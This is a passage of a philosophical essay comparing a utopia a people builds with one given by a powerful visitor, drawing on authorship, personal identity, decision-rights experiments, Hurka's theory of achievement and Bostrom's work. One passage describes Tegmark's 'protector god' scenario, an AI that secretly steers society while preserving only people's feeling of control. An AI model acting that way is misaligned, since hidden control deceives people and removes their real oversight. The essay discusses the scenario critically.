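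At this point the result stops being hers, because her own knowledge and judgment no longer explain the proof's content. It can still become partly hers. If the implant offers her fifty ideas and she works out why forty-nine of them fail, she has done real mathematics. The location of the device matters very little. An implant that only helped her recall her own calculations would diminish her achievement no more than the pill does, and a colleague who whispered the idea to her would diminish it as much as the program does. A harder case is an implant that started with no mathematics and learned everything from her over twenty years. By then it might be as much a part of her mind as her memory is, and the people who gave Robin more credit for writing with a personalised AI may have been reasoning this way.

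Finally, suppose the visitor rewrites her mind overnight. In the morning she has few of her old memories, no interest in her friends, and more talent for geometry than anyone else alive. She proves the conjecture by lunchtime. No program gives her ideas, so the proof belongs to the woman who woke up, although it was too easy for her to be much of an achievement. It is unclear whether she is the same person as the woman who went to bed.

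Kass's council later published a report also called *Beyond Therapy*. It warns of "self-alienation", in which a person gets better, stronger and happier without knowing how, and ties identity to having limits, including memories that are one's own. Limits are a poor guide to identity, because they change whenever a person learns something. Memory is a better guide. Many philosophers since John Locke have used memories to identify a person over time, and later ones have added intentions and character. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that these connections come in degrees, and that once we know how many remain, there may be no further fact about whether the person has survived.

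A girl of five has little in common with the professor she becomes, but each year of her life is closely connected to the next. The rewriting breaks most of these connections in one night. If hardly any remain, the old mathematician is like the music teacher whose pupil wrote symphonies. She wanted a proof and helped create somebody who could find it. If half remain, people could reasonably disagree about whether the proof was hers, and examining her brain more closely wouldn't settle it.

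### A people with new abilities and new values

The same changes can happen to a whole people. Foreign charities have paid for iodised salt, which protects children's developing brains, and nobody thinks that the laws those children later pass belong to the charities. But if five hundred delegates to a constitutional convention all had the same implant, the ideas in their constitution would be the visitor's, even if the debates were lively, the votes were free, and each delegate sincerely believed that she had thought of the two-chamber parliament herself.

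Walzer's Swedish chemical corresponds to the rewriting. The Algerians create the new regime themselves, so it is the work of the people who drank the water. But it is doubtful that they are still the same people in the sense that matters for authorship. They have the same families, villages and names, but not the convictions the earlier Algerians would have used to decide what to build.

A people can survive a complete change of values. The Swedes of 1700 lived under an absolute king, and their descendants became social democrats. That change took more than two centuries, and along the way people argued with their parents and could usually say why they had changed their minds. If the chemical changed the Algerians' values that completely overnight, the old Algerians would have no better claim to the new regime than the old mathematician has to the proof.

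Habermas's complaint doesn't help the old Algerians much, because he was thinking of people who reject the plans that others made for them, and the new Algerians don't reject theirs. Sandel imagined changing a gene so that hens no longer wanted to roam and were content in small cages. Asking the altered hens wouldn't show what was wrong with this, and polling the new Algerians wouldn't help either.

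Values can also change because abilities do. Suppose a people with better memories give up a cruel custom because they notice that the disasters it was supposed to prevent happen just as often without it. They have learned something rather than been given a new value, and they can explain it in terms that would have mattered to them before. Kass's demand for an intelligible link between means and ends is more convincing here than it was for coffee. The visitor could test the link by leaving one province unenhanced and seeing whether patient explanation persuaded the people there too, though the test would fail if only enhanced people could follow the explanation.

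The visitor's original gift is harder to classify, because patience is both an ability and part of a person's character. More patient people will hold longer debates and probably value compromise more. They would still have built their utopia themselves, but the visitor would have somewhat influenced what they wanted to build, as a good school does. If the visitor chose patience because it had foreseen exactly which constitution patient people would write, it would have been steering them, however hard they worked on the draft.

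## Experiments on the value of choosing and controlling

Thought experiments require readers to suppose that a gift is exactly as good as what people would have made themselves, and some readers keep doubting this without noticing. Economists partly avoid this problem by paying participants real money. If a player in a laboratory game keeps a decision for herself when handing it over would have earned her more, researchers can work out how much she gave up to keep it.

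### How much an agent has to offer

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, 2014) measured how much Swiss participants valued the right to decide for its own sake. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (*On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, 2020) repeated the experiment in France and Japan and describe it in detail.

Either of two players, a principal or an agent, can end up with the right to choose between two risky projects. In one of the ten games, the principal's favourite pays her 220 points and the agent 190 if it succeeds, and the agent's favourite pays the reverse. A failed project pays each of them 100. The player who chooses the project also chooses its chance of success, which costs 0.01 times the square of the percentage, so a 50 per cent chance costs 25 points and certainty costs 100.

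Both players write down their project and their chance of success before they know who will decide. The principal also writes down the lowest chance of success at which she would let the agent decide. If the agent has chosen a chance at least that high, he decides, and otherwise she does. She doesn't have to guess how hard he will try, which removes much of the distrust that might otherwise make her keep the decision for herself.

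Suppose she pays for a 50 per cent chance that her own project succeeds. She ends up with 195 or 75 points, or 135 on average. If the agent decides and picks his own favourite, she pays nothing and gets 190 points if it succeeds or 100 if it fails, so a 39 per cent chance of success would give her the same average. If she demands at least a 60 per cent chance before letting him decide and he offers 50, she keeps the right to decide and gives up about 10 points on average.

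She might have demanded 60 for other reasons, such as her attitude to risk or to the agent's earnings. So later in the session the researchers turn her own choices into two lotteries, without telling her where they come from. One has the payoffs she would have faced by keeping the right, and the other has the payoffs she would have faced if the agent had offered exactly her minimum. Each lottery also pays another participant what the agent would have got. She states the smallest certain sum she would accept in place of each lottery.

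In an example that Ferreira and colleagues give, the principal sets her minimum at 40 per cent, then values the control lottery at 140 points and the delegation lottery at 160. When she set the minimum, she was indifferent between the two options, but one of them came with the right to decide. Without that right she prefers the other by 20 points, so the right itself must have been worth 20 points to her. In general,

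value of the right = value of the delegation lottery − value of the control lottery.

On average, the right to decide was worth 27 points to the Swiss participants, about 41 to the French and about 19 to the Japanese when the agent was a person. Across all the French and Japanese versions, people valued the delegation lotteries 13 to 25 per cent more than the control lotteries, and 89 per cent of the 274 principals valued them more on average. Bartling and colleagues found that the right was worth more when the stakes were higher and when the two players' interests were closer together. The second finding is hard to explain by distrust, which should be strongest when their interests are further apart.

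The principal's minimum is a small version of the question of how much better a utopia given to people would have to be before someone preferred it to one that people built.

### Betting on oneself

The principal in that game buys her chance of success but does no work. In Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), *The Control Premium*, participants answered quiz questions themselves. Each chose whether to be paid if she answered her question correctly or if her partner answered a different one correctly. She also reported how likely she thought each of them was to succeed.

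Participants' estimates of their own and their partners' chances matter because people often overrate themselves. A woman who wrongly thinks she is better at history than her partner will bet on herself to make money, so she isn't paying for control. But if she puts her own chance at 60 per cent and her partner's at 65, and still bets on herself, she gives up 5/65, or about 8 per cent, of what she would expect to earn by betting on her partner.

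Participants bet on themselves in 64.9 per cent of the decisions. Given their stated beliefs, they would have done so in 56.4 per cent if they had cared only about money. Owens and colleagues estimate that the average participant would give up 8 to 15 per cent of expected earnings from these bets to keep control. In a 2012 working paper, also called *The Control Premium*, they compared participants' choices with those expected of people who cared only about money and had accurate beliefs. Overconfidence explained some of the difference, but 34 per cent of it could be explained only by a preference for control.

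Answering the question oneself is closer to making something than choosing a number is. But a participant who bets on herself both does the work and avoids depending on her partner, so the bet combines two possible motives. Other researchers have tried to separate such motives.

### Choosing, ruling others and being left alone

A person might want the right to decide because she likes choosing, because she likes having power over others, or because she doesn't want someone else to decide what happens to her. The two best attempts to distinguish these motives reached different conclusions.

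*Decision Rights* (Neri and Rommeswinkel, 2014) reports an experiment with 244 people in Cologne. Pairs of players saw two cards, and one player could bid for the right to pick one. In a typical round, one card was worth 75 points to her and the other 25. If she won, she saw which card was better for her and got 75 points. If she lost, the other player took whichever card suited him, which was equally likely to be her good card or her bad one, so she got 50 points on average. A player who didn't mind risk should therefore bid 25 points.

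Many people dislike risk, so Neri and Rommeswinkel measured each player's attitude to it with a separate set of lotteries. The average bid was still about 11 points higher than expected from these attitudes, roughly a fifth of the 50 points at stake.

To test whether bidders wanted power over the other player, Neri and Rommeswinkel made his payoff the same for both cards in half the rounds, so that the bidder's choice couldn't affect him. People bid no less in those rounds. To test whether bidders simply loved choosing, they ran a version in which the winning bidder found just one card, which was always good for her. She had nothing to choose, but she had kept the other player from choosing for her. People overbid by about as much as before. Neri and Rommeswinkel conclude that most people value the right to decide because they dislike interference. This motive best explained the bids of 77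 per cent of bidders in the one-card version, though it had only 22 bidders.

Ferreira and colleagues instead varied who would decide if the principal gave up the right. In one version it was a person, as before. In another it was a computer program that chose its effort at random. No other person was involved, so the principal could neither escape human interference nor gain power over anyone. In a third, the program decided and a passive person received the agent's payoff, which again gave the principal power over someone.

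People still valued the right at 37 points in France and 41 in Japan when the program replaced the other person, which suggests that they did not mainly want to avoid interference by others. Adding another person did not significantly raise the value, and in Japan it seemed to lower it, though the evidence for that was weak. Ferreira and colleagues call the remaining motive self-reliance, the desire to carry out one's own decision. They also ran extra versions to test whether people were just avoiding randomness, and found no significant sign of it.

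So the studies agree that power over others explains little, but each has a result that the other's favoured motive doesn't predict.

| Case | Did people still pay for the right? | Predicted by dislike of interference | Predicted by self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program decides and nobody else is involved | Yes | No | Yes |
| The winner has only one card to take | Yes | Yes | No |

It may help explain the results that the player with a single card, though she had no choice of card, had already settled her own payoff by bidding high enough. Perhaps people dislike having their outcomes settled by anything outside themselves, whether a person or a program. Ferreira and colleagues suggest instead that the wish to carry out a decision one has already made crowds out the wish for independence. Neri and Rommeswinkel's premium may also include something other than a dislike of interference.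 Every version of their game involved interference, so they could measure its effect only by comparing bids with lottery choices, and someone who simply likes winning auctions would also bid too much.

The disagreement matters for the two utopias. People who only dislike interference should not object to the empty city in the valley, whose builders never knew that anyone would come. People who want to carry out their own decisions might still feel that they had missed something. The computer program in France and Japan is more like the builders than the visitor, since it had no plan for anybody, yet people paid to keep it from making the decision.

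A third experiment, reported in *Don't Patronize Me! An Experiment on Preferences for Authorship* (Lübbecke and Schnedler, 2019), comes closest to authorship. It tested whether people reject interference only to affect the outcome. A fifth of the subjects rejected interference, and Lübbecke and Schnedler explain such behaviour by a preference for authorship. In the published version, they use the same preference to explain a finding by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) that people refuse to rely on algorithms that predict far better than they do, unless they can have some small effect on the prediction. A people that insisted on amending a few clauses of the visitor's constitution might be doing much the same. But people who adjust a forecast may mistakenly believe they are improving it, in which case they want accuracy rather than authorship.

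### What a willingness to pay shows

Economists call the premium an "intrinsic value" because the payoffs don't account for it, but this is different from final value. A man who pays two euros extra to sit in seat 7, his lucky number, places an intrinsic value on the seat in the economists' sense, though it is no better than seat 8. Nozick claimed that people want to act on the world because doing so is important. The experiments support the claim that people want this, but they can't show that it is important.

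The premium might also be a habit. People usually do better making their own decisions than letting strangers decide, because strangers know less about what they want. A player may apply this rule of thumb in a game where it costs her money. Experimenters could check this by showing her how much she lost and letting her choose again. If she still kept the right to decide, she would at least not be making a mistake about the money.

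The sums are small. In France 100 points were worth €2.50, so 37 points came to about 90 cents, in two-and-a-half-hour sessions where students earned around €30 on average. A person may pay 90 cents for something she would never pay a month's wages for. Bartling and colleagues found that the premium grew with the stakes, but they tested only stakes that a laboratory can afford.

Applying the laboratory percentages to a whole world is also risky. The parasite kills 20,000 people a year, so if people valued making the liver drug themselves at 13 per cent of its benefits, they would accept 2,600 extra deaths a year to do so. Hardly anybody would defend that, and the laboratory players had only their own earnings to lose.

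Finally, the players controlled their own decisions, but a citizen who helps build a utopia has only one vote among millions, so she may not get from taking part what the principal gets from keeping her project. Experiments with small teams suggest that how a group decides matters a lot. Teams that agreed smoothly valued the right to decide much less than individuals did, and often hardly at all, but teams that quarrelled over their decisions valued it highly.

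### Rules that a group votes for

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, in *Institutions and Behavior* (2010), studied whether people behave differently under a rule because they chose it. Participants played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players earn the most in total by cooperating, but each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. After several rounds, each group of four voted on a rule that would fine a player who defected against a cooperator. The fine made cooperating the best reply to a partner who cooperated.

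A computer then decided at random whether the votes would count. If they did, the majority's choice took effect. If they didn't, the computer decided at random whether to impose the rule. The players learned which had happened and went on playing. Some groups therefore had the rule because they had voted for it, and others had the same rule because the computer had imposed it.

Simply comparing these groups would be misleading, because groups that vote for a rule contain more people who like it. Suppose that voting itself has no effect, and that under the fine, people who voted for it cooperate 70 per cent of the time and people who voted against it cooperate 30 per cent of the time. A group that adopts the fine by three votes to one will cooperate (3 × 70 + 30)/4 = 60 per cent of the time. A group with one supporter, on which the computer imposes the fine, will cooperate (70 + 3 × 30)/4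 = 40 per cent of the time. The 20-point gap would look like a benefit of democracy, although it comes entirely from who was in each group.

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman could deal with this because everyone voted before knowing whether the votes would count. They could compare people who had voted the same way, some in groups that chose the rule and others in groups that had it imposed on them. After allowing for how people had voted, they found that the rule increased cooperation more when the group had chosen it.

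This is good evidence that the source of a rule can change how well it works. Like Mill's argument about liberty, though, it concerns fragility. If people obey the visitor's laws less faithfully than their own, the given utopia will have more crime and need more police, which makes it a worse world for reasons unrelated to the value of authorship. A fair comparison of the two worlds must assume that the visitor's laws are good enough to get the same cooperation.

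Players may cooperate more when their group's vote settles the matter because they learn that some members support the rule, rather than because they like self-rule. Knowing this gives each player more reason to expect cooperation from the others, and so more reason to cooperate herself. When the computer imposes the rule, she learns nothing about them. One could test this by telling players in both kinds of group how everybody had voted. If the difference disappeared, the vote had worked by giving players information about one another.

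### Asking people about whole societies

Players in laboratory experiments decide about their own payoffs, but people who prefer a utopia that humanity built itself are judging a whole world, often one they will never live in. Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) come closer to this kind of judgment in *Freedom counts*. They asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare sets of options as spectators with nothing at stake. An overwhelming majority attached intrinsic value to freedom, and the results were very similar across countries.

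This supports the idea that people can value freedom without simply enjoying being in charge. But most participants ranked the sets by size, treating more options as more freedom. On that measure, the built and given utopias are equally free if they offer people the same careers, places to live and parties to vote for. Someone who thinks the built one is better must value something other than the number of options.

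Surveys can describe whole societies directly. The physicist Max Tegmark described twelve futures in his book *Life 3.0* and asked the public which they preferred. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reports on the first 14,866 people to respond, and *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises the futures. In "benevolent dictator", everybody knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people think this is good. In "protector god", an almost all-powerful AI makes people happy, but intervenes only in ways that preserve their feeling of controlling their own destiny, and hides so well that many doubt it exists. In "enslaved god", people confine a superintelligence and use it to produce enormous wealth, which can be used for good or bad ends.

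The 14,866 respondents chose to take the survey, and most had presumably come across the book or the institute that published the survey, so we can learn little from their answers about what everyone else thinks, despite the large sample. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of less than one point on any percentage.

Even with a perfect sample, the futures would still differ in several ways at once. Someone who prefers the protector god to the benevolent dictator may dislike strict rules, prefer not to know that an AI is in charge, or want to feel that she controls her life. The last reason would be strange for someone who values self-authorship, because the hidden AI preserves only the feeling of control. The enslaved god obeys humans, but its description doesn't specify whether they use it well, so someone who rejects it may be worried that they would use it badly.

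A better survey would describe a single society to each respondent and vary its features at random. The society could be built by its people or given to them by a visitor, more or less durable, and open to change by its people or not, which makes eight versions. If ratings out of 100 had a standard deviation of 25, researchers would need about 400 people per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point gap between any two versions. The total would be about 3,200 people, fewer than took part in *Freedom counts*. Each respondent should see only one version, because people who read about a built world and a given one side by side can easily guess which answer will make them look independent.

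## What is left when the other objections are removed

Suppose the visitor's gift has none of the usual faults. The hospitals and courts are sturdy, local engineers and lawyers can repair them, and good textbooks explain how everything works. A few provinces have kept the old farms and laws in use, so people could live without the gift if they changed their minds. Before the gift arrived, the people argued for years under no pressure, then sent the visitor one sentence asking for a good world. The visitor supplied it and died soon afterwards, leaving no machine or deputy in charge. The request has to be that short because if the people had sent detailed plans, the world would be partly their own work.

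The built twin of this world has the same hospitals, courts, wealth, art and knowledge. Its people made them over four hundred years and finished on the day the gift arrived in the other world. To keep the past equally hard in both, suppose that the recipients' ancestors spent those centuries on less ambitious things, and that equal numbers of people died of disease and war in the two worlds. A reader who still prefers the built twin can't be worried about breakdowns or masters.

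### Whether the confounds explain everything

A critic of self-authorship can argue as follows:

1. The objection to a given utopia weakens as each confound goes.
2. Nothing but the confounds explains the objection.
3. So the objection is no evidence that self-authorship has value of its own.

Most people will probably find the first premise true of themselves, but this may not help the critic. Someone who values self-authorship can reply that control and understanding are part of it, so the objection weakens because the recipients now have more of what she values.

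The reply is right that a people can be the author of something it doesn't understand or can't undo. But the power to change its institutions is a large part of authoring what comes next, and the request was itself a decision. So the recipients in the purest case already have a good deal of authorship, and lack only authorship of what they received.

The critic therefore needs changes that remove a confound without giving anyone more say, such as making the hospitals unbreakable or proving that the visitor hid no listening devices in them. If those changes remove most of a reader's objection, that reader was mainly worried about fragility and distrust.

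Even with the other objections removed, it would be hard to say how much each one mattered. Suppose a reader gives 40 points to a fragile gift whose giver stays in power. She would give 60 if the gift were only made robust, 45 if the giver only left, and 90 if both happened. Removing fragility adds 20 points if it is done first, but 45 if it is done after the giver leaves. Kagan found this problem with adding up factors. Because of it, even if she takes off only a few points for authorship when the gift is robust and the giver has left, that doesn't show that authorship matters little when the gift is fragile or the giver stays.

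The argument is weakest at its second premise. Suppose the same reader rates the built twin at 95 and the purest gift at 90. The critic can attribute the five-point difference to habit or to lingering doubt about the gift, and the experiments in which people paid to keep control make habit a serious possibility. But the reader may also prefer the built twin because it really is better. The critic can't rule this out by assuming that the confounds fully explain the preference, because that is the question in dispute. The argument works only for readers who, on reflection, rate the twins equally.

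For those readers the conclusion follows, but it is modest. If a cold explains a patient's cough, the cough is no longer a reason to suspect pneumonia, but pneumonia hasn't been ruled out. Similarly, self-authorship might still have value, but its defenders would need another argument for it.

### Welfare, achievement and a shared past

Welfarists think a world is good only to the extent that the lives in it go well for the people living them. They can ask anyone who prefers the built twin to name somebody who is better off in it. A nurse there may be prouder of her country than her counterpart in the given world, but a welfarist can count that pride as part of her welfare and imagine people in the given world enjoying something else just as much.

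One way to test this view is to imagine that the recipients' archives burn, and a well-meaning historian persuades the next generation that its own ancestors built everything. Both peoples are now equally proud. Many readers will still think something is better in the built twin, where the pride is justified. A welfarist might agree that false beliefs make a life go worse, but would add that the historian caused that harm and could repair it by telling the truth.

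The philosopher Thomas Hurka gives a reason to disagree with welfarists. As a perfectionist, he thinks excellence and achievement are good apart from any pleasure they bring. In his half of *Games and the Good*, by Hurka and Tasioulas, he argues that difficult activities are good in themselves. He thinks the people in Nozick's experience machine lack a "rational connection to reality". In knowledge, a person's mind matches the world, and in achievement she makes the world match her mind, and neither match can be just luck.

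Hurka illustrates the value of achievement with a deliberately artificial scoring system. Each goal a person achieves is worth one unit, plus one more for every other goal she achieved as a means to it. Seven unrelated achievements are worth 7. But if one of the seven depends on two others, and each of those depends on two more, the top goal is worth 7, the middle ones 3 each and the bottom ones 1 each, for a total of 17. Founding a system of courts has far more levels than this example. He also thinks an achievement is better if its result is good, so liberating a nation is worth more than winning an equally difficult chess tournament.

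This is a strong argument for the built twin, but it places the value in the builders' activity. If it is right, the built twin has a better past, but the nurse has a better present only if she did some of the building. The argument also depends on what the recipients' ancestors did for four centuries. If they devoted themselves to chess and mountaineering, they may have achieved a great deal on Hurka's scale, and their world would lack only the extra value that comes from a good result.

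Some philosophers think Hurka makes too much of difficulty. In *Defending Games*, C. Thi Nguyen replies that the struggle against obstacles can also be valuable for aesthetic experience, education or fitness. If difficulty in itself adds value, a people that built its utopia on poor soil did something better than one that built the same utopia on good soil. We may well admire the first people more, but it would be odd for the second to wish its soil were worse.

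Other people care more about whose work it was than how hard it was. Suppose that in the society that built its own institutions, no judge may sit alone, because a judge took bribes in a famous case that every schoolchild knows about. The society that was given its institutions has the same rule, and its textbook explains that two judges are harder to bribe than one. Both peoples know the reason for the rule, but the builders also know it from their own history.

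The best argument for this view is that the courts are like a grandmother's ring. Her granddaughter has a reason to cherish it that a stranger doesn't have, and nobody expects the stranger to pay extra for it. Similarly, an impartial observer could call the twin utopias equal while a citizen of the built one reasonably refused to swap. This explains why the preference can feel so strong and be so hard to justify to outsiders. But it gives a people that has neither utopia yet less reason to prefer building one, because people also grow attached to gifts. Few New Yorkers now think of the Statue of Liberty as somebody else's, though the French paid for it.

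### Gifts that come early or finish the job

Now suppose the people of the built twin were still at work when the visitor arrived, and the visitor finished the job one day before they would have. That day matters to welfarists, since the liver parasite kills about 55 people a day. The people's loss on Hurka's scale is surprisingly large. If the visitor achieves only the top goal of the seven, the people keep the other six, and their achievement is worth 10 instead of 17.

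| What the people did | Their score |
|---|---|
| All seven goals | 17 |
| The six lower goals, before the visitor finished | 10 |
| The top three goals, on the visitor's groundwork | 5 |
| One middle goal and the two below it | 5 |
| The four lowest goals only | 4 |

So the value of doing half the work depends on which half, and on whether the people's own goals were connected. But the first loss, from 17 to 10, seems too harsh. If a passer-by lays the last plank of a bridge, the villagers who laid the rest have still built a bridge. The scoring suits cases where people fail to reach a goal better than cases where someone helps them reach it. A fairer version would give the villagers most of the credit for the top goal too.

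It also matters why the visitor came that day. Suppose it had decided four centuries earlier to supply, on a certain date, whatever was still missing. The villagers would have had their bridge that day even if they had never cut a tree, like the man in *Free to Optimize* whose earnings the AI topped up to a fixed total. If the visitor happened to be passing, the bridge depended on the villagers' work.

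If the gift comes a thousand years early, people have barely started. The parasite alone would have killed 20 million people in that time, and most of the builders whose achievements the gift prevents would have lived centuries later. And they might not have succeeded. If humanity had only one chance in three of ever finishing, comparing the gift with a built twin makes going without the gift look better than it is.

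The source of the goods can vary too. Herodotus called Egypt a gift of the river, and nobody thinks less of an Egyptian harvest because the Nile brought the soil. Suppose a people finds a wild plant whose sap kills the parasite. They did no more to create that cure than to create the visitor's pills. If a reader objects to the pills but not the plant, her reason can't be that the people didn't make the cure themselves.

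Someone who still objects may mind being indebted. People owe a river nothing for its benefits, but they may feel indebted to a visitor who helped them and has since died, so can't be repaid. Or she may dislike the thought that somebody else did better than humanity could. Both reasons concern people's relations with a giver, and both could still affect her judgment, unnoticed, in the purest version of the case. She could still say that authorship matters for courts and poems but not for medicines. But then she should regret an unplanned custom as much as a given one, unless she thinks, with Kant, that unplanned work counts as humanity's own.

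### Living on what others made

The inheritance objection is that every generation lives mostly on things it did not make. Four hundred years is about sixteen generations, so if each did an equal share, the people now alive in the built twin made about one sixteenth of their world and received the rest. Their ancestors had also received wheat, numerals and much of their law from strangers. If receiving a world makes it less valuable, that has been true of the world nearly everybody has lived in.

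The usual reply is that an inheritance comes from one's own people. It would be strange, though, to tell a woman who moved to the built twin last spring and is now a citizen that she alone in her street lives in a given utopia. But if joining a people is enough to inherit from them, the visitor could have made everyone on Earth an honorary member of its civilisation before it died. The gift would then have been an inheritance, and surely nothing important would have changed.

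The honorary members lack a connection through work. The builders trained apprentices, left them unfinished jobs, and explained why they had done things as they had. The dentist joins that work when she starts treating patients and voting. Connection through work answers the objection better than membership does, but the recipients can form it too. Once they have run the visitor's hospitals, argued about its laws and trained their own successors, they too have inherited unfinished work from people they knew. So the difference between the twins is greatest on the day the gift arrives and shrinks with each generation.

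### What people could still make

If the visitor left nothing to do, the recipients could not catch up in this way. Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, imagines a "post-instrumental" condition, in which technology is so advanced that no practical purpose requires human effort. According to Hammerton's (2024) review, Bostrom regards the loss of paid work as a relatively superficial problem and "deep redundancy" as a worse one, because even exercise and study would serve no practical purpose if machines could strengthen a person's body while she slept and put knowledge straight into her brain.

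One answer is that people would play games. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she accepts a rule against it because she wants to play golf. Suits thought games would be everyone's main activity in a utopia that supplied every need. One of his characters could order houses by telepathy but builds them by carpentry because it takes more skill.

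Hurka agrees that such games would be worth playing, but he thinks they would lack the value of producing good things "that would not otherwise exist". People could go through all the motions of farming or medicine, but they could also feed or cure everyone by pressing a button. He allows that Suits's utopia might still be better on balance than any world where people's work is needed, much as the best possible world would have no real pain and so no compassion for it.

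One of Bostrom's replies to the problem of purpose is "artificial purpose", in which machines design absorbing challenges for people. According to Hammerton, he also admits that his utopians would fail one of the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's proposed conditions for a meaningful life, which is producing value. He asks why it wouldn't be enough to love and appreciate what is good. That may be enough for an individual, but it won't satisfy someone who cares about collective self-authorship, because a people that only appreciated its world would not be authoring anything.

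She has more to hope for from things that a people can only do for itself. The Astral Codex Ten *Book Review* mentions a grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her, which no machine can do in their place. It also suggests that politics would survive. Bostrom imagines zones without the protection of utopian technology, where a climber who falls on Everest really dies. Suppose the climber has agreed that nobody may rescue her, and then begs for help from the bottom of a crevasse. People would have to decide whether to allow such agreements. A machine might advise them well, but if it decided for them, they would not be governing themselves.

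The purest gift is still far from Bostrom's condition. The visitor left no machines to run the hospitals, so patients die if the nurses stay home. People will still have to study diseases the visitor never heard of and amend their constitution. They have lost the chance to end hunger themselves, but they have centuries of necessary work ahead and more healthy years to do it in.

### What waiting would cost

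So far we have assumed that humanity would finish building the good world at the same moment the gift would deliver it. In a real choice, refusing the gift would mean waiting. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, says that 170,000 people die every day. If the visitor's gift would prevent only one in ten of those deaths, taking four hundred years to build the same world would mean 17,000 more deaths a day, or about 2.5 billion in all if the rate stayed the same. Someone willing to accept up to a million deaths so that humanity could do the work itself would have to take the gift after 59 days.

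Each person can also lose a great deal by refusing the gift. In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because they would stop ageing. He concludes that launching it would raise their life expectancy even if it had almost a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone, since 40/1,400 is about 3 per cent. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds such arguments for haste "abhorrent" in present circumstances, and thinks superintelligence might kill him before he is 65. But the purest gift carries no such risk, so if it could do what Bostrom imagines, a person who refused it would give up 1,360 expected years.

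These calculations count only the length and quality of people's lives. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter pointed out that people may also want to live in a world they understand, and a defender of the paper agreed that they do. A wish to build one's own world is another such preference, but it would have to be extremely strong to justify delaying superintelligence.

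This shows that self-authorship is worth less than billions of lives, but it could still be worth a lot. The harm done by waiting depends on what the visitor offers. Nobody dies if a people turns down a finished concert hall and spends thirty years building its own. So someone who values self-authorship can sensibly accept the pills and refuse the concert hall. Courts are a harder case, because bad ones imprison innocent people while citizens learn to design better ones. Perhaps she would adopt the visitor's rules of evidence at once and take time to debate the rest.

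### Whether people would want fewer gifts

Her remaining preference might still be only an attachment to how things are. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, propose a check for this. They ask anyone who thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity whether it would be good to reduce it. If she thinks both changes would be bad, she has to explain why the present amount is best. If she can't, she may have status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. Their example is human intelligence, which few people would want to lower.

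Anyone who thinks it would be bad for a people to have received a larger share of its world from others should say whether a smaller share would be good. Burning the libraries so that children could rediscover geometry would be appalling, but that example tests how much people value geometry. Bostrom and Ord accept that the losses involved in a change can be a good reason to oppose it in either direction. A fairer test changes only the past. Suppose a people has always believed that foreign sailors taught it to write, and archaeologists then find tablets proving that it invented writing alone. A citizen who thinks this makes her people's history better passes the test, because she consistently prefers fewer gifts. A citizen who doesn't care may only have been defending the amount of help she was used to.

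Bostrom and Ord also have a Double Reversal Test, in which a disaster first moves the quantity in the opposite direction from the proposed change. Suppose a volcano buries half of a country's hospitals, and the visitor replaces them exactly. Almost everyone would accept the replacements. Years later, the citizens dig out the old hospitals and find them intact. They now have many more hospitals than before the eruption, and a larger share of them are gifts. If they wouldn't demolish the visitor's hospitals to restore the old proportion, it is hard to see why they should have refused the same hospitals had the volcano never erupted.

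That is a good argument for accepting the gift. It is a weaker argument against the value of authorship, because Bostrom and Ord mainly set aside the possibility that a state of affairs is better or worse depending on how it came about. The citizens could keep all of the visitor's hospitals and still be fonder of the ones they dug out of the ash. Bostrom and Ord also say that their test is less decisive for very large changes, such as a utopia. Clarke (2016) argues that defenders of the status quo can meet the test's challenge in a way Bostrom and Ord missed, and that the test is useful in fewer cases than they thought.
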